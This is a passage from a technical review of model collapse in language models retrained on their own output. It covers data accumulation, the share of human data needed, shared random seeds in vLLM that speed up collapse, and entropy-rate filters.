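The word counts pool many texts. In the human stories, different words made up only 2.23% of all words, which would be impossible within a single story of about 400 tokens. A low distinct-3 could therefore come from loops within texts or from resemblance between them, but one example suggests loops. After a few rounds, an abstract about machine translation kept adding sentences with links to code, data or a leaderboard, though the addresses changed. Guo, Shang and colleagues also report that coherence between sentences declined, but they don't give a score.

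### Early gains in correctness and regularity

A loop that loses variety can still appear to improve. In the experiment with logical expressions, the first model was trained only on true expressions, but about 20% of its output was false. The share of true expressions then rose, and reached 100% by round 6 in the loop that used only the newest data. Briesch and colleagues suggest that self-training might improve correctness.

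Their own follow-up points to a simpler explanation, which is that the loop evidently amplified whichever kind of expression was in the majority. When they started with only false expressions, the model ended up writing only false ones. When they started with an equal mixture, one of five runs moved quickly to true expressions, one moved slowly in the same direction, one moved quickly to false expressions, and two were still balanced after ten rounds. Amplifying the majority helps if most of the model's answers are already right, and makes things worse if most are wrong.

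Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, describe a temporary gain in much larger models. They expected this gain because, in research on iterated learning, languages become more regular but lose their usefulness if nobody has to communicate with them. They ran LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B through ten rounds of self-training. In each round, the latest model continued 50,000 short prompts at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95, and they trained the next model on these texts, starting from the original weights. They ran every condition with five random seeds.

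The main measure is compositionality, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures, calculated as a rank correlation between distances in meaning and distances in form. In LLaMA-2 it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by round 3, then fell to 0.31 by round 10. Accuracy on a separate test, in which the model has to understand new combinations of familiar words, also rose and then fell, from 0.34 to 0.39 and then to 0.21. Compositionality in Mistral also peaked in round 3.

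The early rise in compositionality might only mean that the loop removed irregularities from the original text. To check this, Guo, Wu and Yiu started another loop with artificial text that contained no irregular forms. Compositionality still rose before it fell, but only from 0.52 to 0.54 over five runs, which is weak evidence against the simpler explanation. The peak also moved when they changed the loop, which is more persuasive. It came in round 4 at a temperature of 1.0 and in round 2 at 0.5, and cutting the training set to 5,000 passages moved it to round 1 or 2. These results fit the iterated-learning account, but they would also fit a general bias towards common patterns that first removes exceptions and later removes useful variety.

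In the same experiment, the rarest quarter of 50 sentence constructions kept only 32% of its original entropy after ten rounds, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions whose use depends on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted about four rounds on average, while purely grammatical ones lasted nearly nine. The share of regular verb forms rose in all three languages the study tested, from 0.62 to 0.87 in English, from 0.48 to 0.70 in German and from 0.71 to 0.91 in Turkish. Rare irregular forms disappeared first. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by round 3, while "went" mostly survived.

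One of the study's supporting results is hard to interpret. When word frequency falls with rank $r$ as $r^{-\alpha}$, a larger exponent $\alpha$ means that common words dominate more. The exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82, which Guo, Wu and Yiu take as a sign of a narrower vocabulary. On its own, though, a lower exponent describes a more even use of words. The most common word is 138 times as frequent as the hundredth when the exponent is 1.07, but only 44 times when it is 0.82. The study also doesn't measure loops within a text. A program could still parse at least 94% of the output in round 10, so the models weren't producing random lists of words, but a repeated sentence would parse just as well.

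### Synthetic text compared with further training

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at predicting general text even if people wrote the training data, so comparing a model trained on synthetic text with the original mixes the effect of the synthetic text with the effect of further training. To separate the two, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, further trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds, using only text from the previous round's model. As a control, they trained parallel copies on fresh human text, with the same number of tokens and the same settings.

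By round 5, the self-trained Pythia's perplexity on unseen human text was 2.13 times its control's, and the self-trained Gemma's was 1.46 times its control's. The Pythia control's perplexity had risen from 23.2 to roughly 30, while the Gemma control's had fallen. The self-trained Pythia must therefore have reached about 64, or 2.8 times its starting value. Comparing it only with that starting value would have overstated the harm from self-training.

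This experiment also avoids the usual sampling bias. The models wrote from an empty prompt at a temperature of 1, with no top-p or top-k limit. At the start of a round, training on such text has no preferred direction on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right]=0.$$

A text's gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that text more probable. Over infinitely many samples from the model itself, these changes cancel out. The decline must therefore come from the finite sample or from details of the training. For example, Gupte and colleagues joined the sampled texts and cut them into blocks of 512 tokens, so some blocks began in the middle of a text. With their Adam-type optimiser, random noise can also move the weights almost as far as a real signal would.

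Each model went through the loop only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. The smaller gap for Gemma doesn't establish that larger models are safer, because Gemma was trained with a lower learning rate and a less precise number format that can round very small weight changes to zero.

Gupte and colleagues mainly wanted to see what happens inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that translate a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Autoencoders trained on the original models fitted the models from each later round less well. In Gemma, the fit hardly changed in an early layer but became much worse in a late one. Adapting the autoencoder to the new model restored most of the fit, but in Pythia some information that had been concentrated in one or a few features remained spread over more of them. A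 steering vector computed for the original model might therefore also fit later models less well, especially in late layers, but Gupte and colleagues didn't test steering. They also didn't measure variety, loops or coherence.

### Why keeping the old text limits random error

All the loops described so far discarded the earlier text in every round, except the version with 10% original data. Guo, Shang and colleagues justify this partly by citing the 2023 preprint in which Shumailov and colleagues say that collapse is weaker but still unavoidable when all data accumulates.

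That claim comes from simulations of the bell-curve loop described in the theory section, and the plots in the preprint can be read more optimistically. The original curve had a standard deviation of 1. When Shumailov and colleagues used only the newest numbers in each round, the scale for the error in the mean runs up to about 0.8. When they added each batch to a common pool but drew only a fixed number from it for fitting, the scale ends near 0.4, and the estimates jump around. When they fitted the curve to the whole pool, the scale ends near 0.1, and they note that the variance of the estimates decreases over time. These are single runs, and the first plot covers more sample sizes than the other two.

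In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) challenged the view that repeated self-training must end in collapse. They proved that the error can stay below a fixed bound over any number of rounds if each round adds its text to the earlier data. Their experiments also supported accumulating data. *Collapse or Thrive?*, by Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, continued this line of work, and the next section discusses an audit of its data.

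Estimating a single mean is enough to see why such a bound exists. Suppose the first model estimates the mean from $M$ human data points with a known standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of its error is $\sigma^2/M$. If every later model uses only $M$ new points from its predecessor, it inherits the old error and adds a new one of the same size. After $t$ rounds, the variance is

$$(t+1)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

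If the data accumulates, the second batch makes up half of the total, the third makes up a third, and so on. A new error moves the estimate by only that fraction, and its contribution to the variance shrinks with the square of the fraction:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right)\;<\;\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\approx 1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

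The variance never exceeds 1.64 times that of the first model. If each model trains on a random selection of $M$ points from the accumulated data, the variance stays below about 3.3 times the original. The estimate then fluctuates from round to round, as in the simulation, but it doesn't drift away.

Keeping the old data points matters more than having a larger amount of data, because the old points hold the estimate in place. If a loop instead threw away all earlier text in each round and wrote a new dataset as large as the accumulated one, its variance would be $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ times the original, which grows slowly but without limit.

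### Why a consistent bias behaves differently

The bound applies only to random errors. Suppose that every new batch is also off by the same amount $b$ in the same direction, perhaps because of the sampling settings. When data accumulates, the estimate shifts by $b/2$, then $b/3$, then $b/4$. The total shift has no upper limit, but it grows only logarithmically, like the effect of temperature on accumulated data. The table compares the options in this simple model, with random error given as the variance relative to the first model and the shift given in multiples of $b$.

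| Training data in each round | Random error, 10 rounds | Random error, 100 rounds | Shift, 10 rounds | Shift, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 11 | 101 | 10 | 100 |
| New batch as large as the accumulated data | 3.0 | 5.2 | 10 | 100 |
| All batches so far | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 90% newest text, 10% fresh human data | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 9.0 |

The last row levels off for both kinds of error because the share of human data never falls. With accumulation, that share falls towards zero, so the shift continues. But in this example, the accumulating loop takes more than 12,000 rounds to shift as far as the loop with 10% fresh human data. With half human data, the shift would level off at $1b$, which accumulation exceeds in the third round.

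Briesch and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with logical expressions. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which introduced the same bias in every round. Variety fell to zero when they replaced all the data each round, but by only 36% in 50 rounds when they kept all earlier data and added no new human data. When they kept the dataset the same size and replaced a tenth of it each round, variety fell by 68%. When they replaced a quarter each round, it fell to zero within 50 rounds.

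Partial replacement gradually removes the original data, which accumulation keeps in full. If each round replaces a tenth of a fixed-size dataset, only 0.5% of the original data remains after 50 rounds. In an accumulating dataset with batches of equal size, the original data still makes up 2% of the total. Briesch and colleagues expect every version to lose all its variety eventually. Their longest runs can't confirm this, because a slow decline over 50 rounds looks much like levelling off.

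### How much human text is enough

A developer can also reserve a constant share of each training set for human text. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) examines when this works. Briesch and colleagues describe this work on image generators as one of two studies in which fresh real data could keep a loop stable. Xie and Hu also cite a proof that the share of real data has to be high enough.

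The temperature formula from the theory section gives an idea of how high. Take a choice between two continuations whose probability is close to 50%, and let $d_t$ be its distance from 50% after $t$ rounds. Sampling at a temperature $\tau$ divides a small distance by $\tau$. If a share $\lambda$ of the training data is synthetic and training copies the mixture perfectly, then

$$d_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,d_0+\frac{\lambda}{\tau}\,d_t.$$

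The distance settles near its original value only if $\lambda<\tau$, so the human share must exceed $1-\tau$. At a temperature of 0.8, the threshold is 20%. A 52/48 choice settles at about 58/42 with 25% human text and at about 89/11 with 10%. A loop with a human share just below the threshold doesn't collapse completely, because the human text always puts some weight on the less likely option, but it loses much more variety than one just above it.

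The experiments partly agree with this rough calculation. Briesch and colleagues let the dataset grow and added fresh human data in every round. Variety fell by 36% when human data made up 1% of each addition, by 22% at 10%, and by 11% at 25%. Guo, Shang and colleagues found that fresh human stories helped very little. Human text made up about a fifth of their mixture, while the calculation would require more than 30% at their temperature of 0.7.

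The early OPT-125M experiment doesn't fit as well. Its models lost little performance with 10% original data, even though they generated text with beam search, which introduces a strong bias. The human prompts in every round and the additional training may have helped. The experiment also measured how well the models predicted human text, and a model can get better at that without writing more varied text.

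### Why the studies disagree about collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the case for accumulation. Guo, Wu and Yiu summarize it as finding that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. Xie and Hu report both this kind of result and the finding that accumulation helps, and add that larger models tend to make the problem worse.

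The two results can both be true if they refer to different limits. Suppose that 1% of a dataset is synthetic and its mean is off by $\delta$. With $N$ data points, the expected squared error of the estimated mean is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+(0.01\,\delta)^2.$$

The first term disappears as the dataset grows, but the second stays. If $\delta$ is half a standard deviation, the two terms are equal at 40,000 data points, and beyond that more data of the same kind helps less and less. This is collapse if the term means an error that more data can't remove, but not if it means an error that grows from round to round. The remaining error is also tiny in this example, so readers can't judge the damage from the word "collapse" alone.

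Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found eight different definitions in the literature and criticised many experiments for unrealistic conditions. The experiments in this section show how much the evidence varies in practice:

| Models | How they wrote the text | Resemblance between samples | Loops within a text | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Beam search | Not measured | Examples only | Only through perplexity |
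| Logic model, 10.6 million parameters | Temperature 0.8 | Edit distance | Not measured | Share of invalid expressions |
| OPT-350M | Top-p with temperatures of 0.3 to 0.7 | Self-BLEU, syntax, meaning | Pooled word counts only | Described without a score |
| LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B | Temperature 0.8, top-p 0.95 | Variety of constructions | Not measured | Share of text a program can parse |
| Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B | Full distribution, temperature 1 | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

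These experiments support the claim that repeatedly training a model on its own output can reduce variety or make the model worse at predicting human text. They give only anecdotal evidence that the output turns into repeated phrases, because none of them counted repetition within individual texts from round to round.

The complaint about unrealistic conditions is largely fair, and several of the researchers agree. Briesch and colleagues call training only on the newest output the most extreme case and note that real datasets would normally still contain the original data. Gupte and colleagues trained only on synthetic data to isolate the effect, but acknowledge that mixtures are more realistic. A developer who self-trains a model also usually has the original weights and data, so they can restart from an earlier version if later rounds can't repair the damage.

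The spread of model-written text on the web is harder to imitate in an experiment. Guo, Shang and colleagues considered trying and concluded that it was impossible. They needed synthetic text that real users had posted, but the collection they considered raised copyright problems. They also couldn't estimate how much of the web is model-written, because no method could reliably detect such text.

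## Experiments on random seeds shared across samples and rounds

Some self-training loops lose most of their variety within a few rounds, although random drift at normal sample sizes should take hundreds of rounds to have that effect. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that reusing random numbers can cause this faster loss. If every text in a round is generated with the same random numbers, and the next round uses them again, a phrase that those numbers happen to make more common can spread through the whole training set.

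The study used eight base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, the latest model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. A filter removed very short and repetitive texts, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on 2,100 of the rest. The main measure was distinct-4, pooled over 800 texts.

Two of the loops used StableLM-2-1.6B and differed in a single line of code. Distinct-4 fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds when every round used the random seed 42, but stayed above 0.95 when each round used a new seed.

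### How one seed gives every text the same draws

A seed sets the starting state of a random number generator, so the same seed always produces the same numbers. vLLM, the program that ran the models, draws a random number $q_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The numbers come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which produces many small values and a few large ones. The program then writes the token with the largest ratio

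$$\frac{p_v}{q_v},$$

where $p_v$ is the token's probability. Each token wins with probability $p_v$, so this is just a fast way to do ordinary sampling.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and get the random draws 1.0, 0.4 and 0.9. Dividing each probability by its draw gives 0.6, 0.75 and 0.11, so the sampler picks the second token, which has the largest ratio. If another prompt leads to probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the same draws make the sampler pick the second token again. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it picks the first.

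Each request with a seed gets its own random number generator. If a user sends a batch of prompts with one settings object that contains one seed, all the generators start in the same state, and every text gets the same random draw at each position. Each text is still a correct sample on its own, so testing texts individually can't reveal the problem.

The effect appears before any training. StableLM-2-1.6B wrote the token for "in" at one position in 262 of 800 texts, when about five would be expected from the token's frequency at other positions. In five of the models, 6% to 9% of the texts began with the same three words as another text. When each request had its own seed, at most 0.3% did.

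Liu and Han also reconstructed the random draws from the seed and used them to replay 24 texts from each of two models. This recovered at least 97% of the tokens that had not been the most probable choice, compared with 4% for draws from a different seed. The shared phrases therefore come from the random numbers.

### Sharing and replay matter only together

A single fixed seed gives all the texts in a batch the same random draws and repeats those draws in the next round. To separate these effects, the study tested all four combinations. The table shows distinct-4 before training and after three rounds.

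| Seed within a batch | Seeds in later rounds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all requests | Same | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| One for all requests | New | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| One per request | Same | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| One per request | New | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Variety collapsed only when samples in a batch shared the same random draws and those draws were reused across rounds. Repeating a loop with identical settings changed the final value by up to 0.017, far less than the drop in variety. The training step used the same seed in every round under all four conditions, so a repeated training seed can't explain why only one condition collapsed.

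Seven of the eight models lost variety quickly when every sample and round used the same seed, and ended with a distinct-4 between 0.045 and 0.38. With separate seeds, all seven stayed at 0.98 or higher. The eighth model, SmolLM2-1.7B, fell only to 0.97 even with the shared seed.

Liu and Han ran most conditions only once. In the three models they tested with a second starting seed, the contrast between shared and separate seeds was the same, so the main result doesn't depend on the starting seed being 42. The work is a preprint, and no independent replication or published reply seems to exist yet.

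### How one phrase takes over

In the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B loop, the phrase that spread was "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions". It appeared in 2 of 800 texts before training, in 16 after the first round, in 577 after the second and in all 800 after the third. It didn't occur in any prompt, or in any text that the original model wrote with separate seeds. It appeared about 75 words into the first two texts and stayed at roughly that position in later rounds.

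A phrase that spread in early rounds could still become rare later. "La County Public Library" was in 19% of the texts after one round and 26% after two, but in under 1% after three. Models that number their tokens the same way developed some of the same phrases. For example, both Qwen models wrote about a "car wash", but neither did so in the loops with separate seeds.

In four collapsed loops, one phrase ended up in 99% to 100% of the texts. This is an extreme form of similarity between texts, and it can occur without a token loop in any of them. The filter checked each text separately, so it couldn't detect a phrase that occurred once in every text. Sampling also penalized repeated tokens, but only within a text.

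The collapsed text was also incoherent. The StableLM-2-1.6B texts had a perplexity of about 3,200 under GPT-2 Large, compared with 86 before training, because they consisted largely of unrelated capitalised words. A check that looks for loops by flagging low perplexity would therefore have missed this collapse.

### Why fresh draws average out and replayed ones do not

A simple equation shows how the same draws can have such different effects. Consider one token at one position, and assume that it has the same probability $p$ in every text. If its draw is $x$, it wins when every other token has a smaller ratio than $p/x$. Averaged over the other tokens' draws, this happens with probability

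$$w_x(p)=\exp\left(-\frac{x(1-p)}{p}\right).$$

If all texts share the draw $x$, the token therefore appears in a share of about $w_x(p)$ of them. Suppose that training closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap between the token's old probability and this share. Then, after round $r$,

$$p_{r+1}\approx p_r+\eta\,[\,w_x(p_r)-p_r\,].$$

With a new draw in each round, the expected change is zero, because

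$$\mathbb{E}[w_x(p)]=\int_0^\infty e^{-x}\,e^{-x(1-p)/p}\,dx=\int_0^\infty e^{-x/p}\,dx=p.$$

The probability then changes only by random drift. If the same $x$ recurs, the probability usually keeps moving in the same direction, so the random draw acts as a consistent bias.

Take a token with a probability of 5%, and let $\eta$ be 0.5:

| Draws in the three rounds | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
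|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 5% | 22% | 53% | 74% |
| 0.05, 1, 1 | 5% | 22% | 12% | 6% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

A single lucky draw raises the token's probability in the first two rows. The increase continues only if the draw returns.

The token gains from a draw only if

$$x<\frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p}.$$

A token with a probability of 5% grows if its draw is below 0.158, which happens about 15% of the time. This limit is lower for rarer tokens, so a very rare token needs an exceptionally small draw to grow. With a draw of 0.05, for example, a token grows if it starts above about 1.1% and shrinks if it starts below that.

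Giving each text its own seed protects against this growth, even if the same seeds are reused in every round. The token then gets a different random draw in each text, so its gains in some texts nearly cancel its losses in others.

Changing the shared seed each round removes the consistent bias but leaves strong random drift. For a rare token, each round adds about a thousand times as much variance as it would with 2,100 independent texts. In this simplified model, the batch limits drift only about as well as two independent texts would.

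The real loops with changing shared seeds drifted far less than that comparison suggests, perhaps because the same token has different probabilities after different prompts. But phrases still spread in two of the three loops that ran for eight rounds. In StableLM-3B, "British Army Chief General" grew from 3% of the texts after four rounds to 15% after eight. In Minitron-4B, one phrase rose from 7% to 30% in the final round.

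The equation can't predict which models are most at risk. If $\eta$ were the same for all models, those with the most shared openings before training should lose variety fastest. But when 13 models trained on a common pool of text, those with more shared openings tended to keep more variety (rank correlation 0.65). How strongly each model responds to training apparently matters more, and Liu and Han don't know what determines that response.

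### What stays in the weights

To find out how much of the collapse was in the weights, Liu and Han sampled from the third-round StableLM-2-1.6B model of the collapsed loop with a separate seed for each request. Distinct-4 rose from 0.15 to 0.82, but the phrase that had filled every earlier text still appeared in 46% of the new ones, and a second phrase appeared in 39%. Perplexity was 842, compared with 128 for a model from the loop with separate seeds.

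In the reverse test, the model from the loop with separate seeds wrote one batch under the shared seed. Distinct-4 was 0.97, almost as high as for the original model. A shared seed barely reduces diversity in a single batch, so the loss of diversity builds up through training.

About 72% of the collapsed model's training texts contained the phrase, so with separate seeds the model wrote the phrase less often than it appeared in training. Loops in which only 30% of the requests shared a repeated seed showed the same pattern. Once a phrase was in at least 15% of the training texts, in the other 70% of requests the next model wrote it at about half to three quarters of its rate in training. This suggests that a phrase would gradually fade if a developer switched to separate seeds, but nobody continued a collapsed loop with separate seeds to check.

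While the shared seed remains in use, it can also damage texts that don't use it. In StableLM-3B with 30% shared seeds, one phrase appeared in 94% of the texts with the shared seed after three rounds, but in only 8% of the others. Two rounds later, it appeared in 31% of the others. A developer who checks only texts with separate seeds might therefore notice the problem late.

### What happens without replay

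Separate seeds didn't make every loop safe. In five of the eight models, distinct-4 stayed close to 1, and perplexity after three rounds was between a third higher and about twice as high as at the start. In StableLM-2-1.6B, perplexity rose from 94 to 145 in three rounds, then levelled off, reaching 147 after five. Over the same short period, a continued version of this loop also levelled off, with a perplexity of 132 after three rounds and 133 after five.

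The other three models became incoherent within three rounds. Granite-3.3-2B produced lists of unrelated words after two rounds and loops of brackets and punctuation after three. By then, 93% of its texts contained a run of at least six symbols, compared with 1% before training. Its distinct-4 was still 0.996. One likely reason is that distinct-4 counts sequences of words, so a long run of symbols without spaces counts as a single unusual word.

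Perplexity rose from 104 to 669 in two rounds, which revealed the problem. It then fell to 319 as the output changed from word lists to loops of punctuation, which are easier to predict than random words. Someone who didn't read the texts could mistake this fall for a partial recovery. A second run showed the same rise and fall.

Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B declined more slowly, and their output turned into word lists and text that switched between languages. After three rounds, their perplexity was 2.6 and 3.5 times the starting value, respectively. Liu and Han didn't test whether the prompts or the training settings caused this incoherence. The penalties for repeated tokens are one possible cause, because they push the text towards less probable words in every round.

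### No effect at a lower temperature

At a temperature of 0.7, reusing the shared seed made no clear difference. The study compared shared and separate seeds for six rounds in both StableLM models, and the final distinct-4 values differed by less than 0.02. In StableLM-2-1.6B with separate seeds, distinct-4 fell slowly from 0.991 to 0.916.

At a lower temperature, a less probable token needs a smaller draw to beat the most probable one. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. With the same draws of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.9, the first token now wins instead of the second.

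The phrases that spread were also different. With separate seeds at this temperature, the most common phrase in StableLM-2-1.6B's output after three rounds was "In addition to being", which appeared in 6% of the texts. This seems to reflect the bias towards probable text that low temperatures introduce, which occurs even without shared random numbers.

### Which other loops could be affected

Shared seeds cannot have caused the repeated phrases that Shumailov and colleagues reported, because their beam search made no random draws. Briesch and colleagues sampled randomly, but it is unknown whether they reused a seed. Their temperature of 0.8 lies between the two that Liu and Han tested.

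The evidence is firmer for one published project, *Collapse or Thrive?* by Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues. Its sampling script sends 64 identical empty prompts at a time, requests 64 texts for each, and gives all the prompts the same seed. The seed changes with each call, but the count restarts at zero in every run, so each round uses the same seeds.

Liu and Han ran this type of call with a small substitute model and the project's specified version of vLLM. The 4,096 outputs contained only 64 distinct texts, each appearing 64 times. They then examined three of the project's released datasets from Gemma-2-27B, with 12,531 texts each. One dataset from the second round contained only 907 distinct texts, 167 of which appeared between 54 and 60 times each. Copies of these 167 texts made up three quarters of the dataset.

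The copy counts fit the shared seed well, but they don't prove that it caused all the duplicates. For example, the script doesn't explain why some texts appeared exactly four times, and the model might have produced some copies under any seed. The audit also doesn't show how much the duplicates affected the project's conclusions. Identical prompts produce complete copies, whereas the StableLM loops used different prompts and produced shared phrases. Still, 64 copies of a text contain no more information than one, so duplicates on this scale would make random drift much faster than the dataset's size suggests.

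Fixed seeds are a normal way to make experiments repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes seeds for individual requests as a feature of SGLang, a program for running language models. An official example in the *Batch Invariance* guide for vLLM, another such program, uses seed 42. vLLM's *Reproducibility* guide doesn't mention that requests with the same seed share their random draws.

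A developer can avoid the problem and keep an experiment repeatable by calculating a separate seed for each request from a starting seed, the round number and the request number. Separate seeds also matter in loops with a steering vector, because if the vector and a shared seed are both reused in every round, either could be the reason a phrase spreads.

Leaving out the seed also gives each request separate draws in the version of vLLM that Liu and Han tested, but this isn't true on all hardware. On one type of AMD chip, vLLM's current code gives all requests without a seed the same draws if no top-k or top-p limit is set. The general seed is 0 by default, so restarting the program each round could repeat those draws. Both conditions for the fast collapse might then occur without anyone choosing a seed, though no published experiment appears to have tested this.

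## Experiments that filter the output before retraining

Some filters slowed the decline, others made no measurable difference, and at least one sped it up. A filter should help if it removes bad text before the next model trains on it. But the effect depends largely on which kinds of text the filter tends to keep, because the next model learns to produce more of them.

### An entropy rate based on match lengths

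Mitchell tested a filter that needs nothing but the text itself. At each word of a document, it measures how far the following words copy something from earlier in the same document. Let $\Lambda_i$ be the length of the shortest word sequence that starts at position $i$ and hasn't occurred before that position. The Kontoyiannis entropy rate of a text with $n$ words is

$$\hat H_K=\frac{n\log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Lambda_i}$$

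in bits per word. Repetition produces long matches, which lower the value.

In the eight words "the cat sat and the cat sat down", the first four are new, so each has $\Lambda_i=1$. At the fifth word, "the cat sat" has occurred before but "the cat sat down" hasn't, so $\Lambda_5=4$. The last three values are 3, 2 and 1. The sum is 14, and the entropy rate is $8\times 3/14=1.71$ bits per word. Eight different words would give 3 bits per word. A 1,500-word document that only repeats one 100-word paragraph has an entropy rate of about 0.03 bits per word.

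The first words of a text have little earlier text to match, so the estimate is too high for short texts. Mitchell therefore scored the first 1,500 words of each document.

### Six rounds with different filters

In each round of Mitchell's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote two documents on each of the same 40 topics, with a prompt asking for at least 3,000 words. The unfiltered loop trained on 40 of these 80 documents, chosen at random. A second loop trained on the 40 with the highest average next-token entropy, which Mitchell calculated from the model's log-probabilities. A third used the 40 with the highest Kontoyiannis entropy rate. Every loop kept ten encyclopaedic, ten scientific, ten conversational and ten creative documents, so filtering could not shift the mix towards one kind of writing.

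After six rounds, the documents had an average entropy rate of 0.79 bits per word in the unfiltered loop, 1.16 with the log-probability filter and 1.43 with the entropy-rate filter. Mitchell ran two more loops with simple text-based filters. One kept the documents that the compression program gzip could shrink least, and the other kept those with the fewest repeated 4-grams. The table shows the differences from the unfiltered loop after six rounds.

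| Documents kept | Distinct-3 | Vocabulary | Rep-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy rate | +42% | +30% | −19% |
| Hardest to compress | +17% | +17% | −7% |
| Highest token entropy (log-probability filter) | +7%, not significant | +4%, not significant | −3%, not significant |
| Fewest repeated 4-grams | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

The entropy-rate filter worked best, but it didn't stop the decline. The 40 documents it selected before any training averaged 3.98 bits per word. The other 40 can't score below zero, so all 80 must have averaged at least 1.99, compared with 1.43 after six rounds. In a regression over all rounds, the filtered loop's decline per round was not significantly slower than the unfiltered loop's (p = 0.067).

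Mitchell ran each loop only once. The significance tests compare documents from different loops, so they can't show how much the result would change if someone repeated a loop. The paper also gives p < 0.001 for the difference between 1.43 and 1.16 in one place and p = 0.088 in another. A replication with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct provides better support. After six rounds, the model's entropy rate was 2.12 without a filter, 2.41 with the log-probability filter and 2.91 with the entropy-rate filter.

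Selecting for unusual word sequences could favour nonsense. To check this, Mitchell had GPT-4o-mini rate the coherence of the final documents from 1 to 5. The score was 2.35 with the entropy-rate filter and 2.20 without a filter, so the filter did not visibly reduce coherence. But both scores are low, and a reader would probably have been unhappy with the documents from either loop.

The filters also did not help the model's general abilities. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, accuracy fell from 72.9% to about 67% after one round. After six rounds, it was between 65.2% and 65.7% in all three main loops. Accuracy did not decline significantly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But Mitchell used only 1,000 questions from each, so a drop of three or four percentage points could easily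 have gone undetected.

### Why the log-probability filter failed

Before training, average token entropy varied widely between documents, with a standard deviation of 2.17 bits, mainly because the model was more familiar with some topics than others. Documents on the same topic had nearly the same average entropy whether or not they repeated themselves, so the filter selected for topic more than for quality.

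After one round of fine-tuning, the standard deviation was only 0.13 bits. The model's certainty now varied little from topic to topic, and the filter was ranking documents by differences that were mostly noise. The spread of a perplexity-based score also shrank, by a factor of 9 to 11.

The selections suggest that the log-probability filter gave Mitchell almost no information about repetition. Within each kind of writing, both filters selected, on average, 35% of the documents that at least one of them selected. Two random selections of 10 documents from the same 20 would give about 34%.

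This is surprising because token entropy and the entropy rate had agreed well in an earlier test on documents from GPT-4o. Much of that agreement arose because creative and conversational texts scored high on both measures and scientific texts scored low. A filter that compares scientific texts only with one another can't use differences between kinds of writing.

### Why counting repeated 4-grams didn't help

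The 4-gram filter's failure is harder to understand, since the filter selected directly against the kind of repetition that grew. Mitchell doesn't explain it. One possible reason is that rep-4 counts repeats but doesn't measure how long they are.

Suppose a 1,500-word document copies an earlier passage of 103 words, which creates 100 repeated 4-grams. Another document of the same length reuses 100 separate four-word phrases, such as "on the other hand". If the rest of each document consists of new words, both have the same rep-4, but the first has an entropy rate of 2.3 bits and the second 6.3 bits. The entropy-rate filter would reject the first document, which looks much more like the beginning of a token loop, while the 4-gram filter would either keep both or reject both.

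Another possible reason is that in every loop, before training, Mitchell cut off each selected document where its 4-grams started to repeat. This already removed much of what the 4-gram filter would have kept out of the training data. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and because each loop was run only once, chance may also have played a part.

### Repetition grew without repetitive training text

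Because of these cuts, the training texts should have contained few loops, if any, but the models still became more repetitive. In a document about unexpected kindness from strangers, from the last unfiltered round, the model wrote eight short sections and then alternated between two nearly identical paragraphs until it reached the length limit.

So deleting every visible loop from the training text doesn't guarantee that the next model will be free of loops. The experiment doesn't show what caused them, but the small training set is a plausible cause. Each round trained for three passes on only 40 documents, always about the same topics. Average token entropy was already low after the first round in all three main runs. As the section on repetition explained, a model that is very certain of its next token has more difficulty leaving a loop.

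The damage was also easy to miss when looking only at the start of a document. Mitchell calculated MAUVE, a score for how closely two collections of text resemble each other, from the first 512 tokens of each document. The score was at least 0.987 out of 1 in all three main loops. The damage in the document about kindness would not have shown up in such a test, because its opening sections were normal.

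### Selecting text that surprises the model

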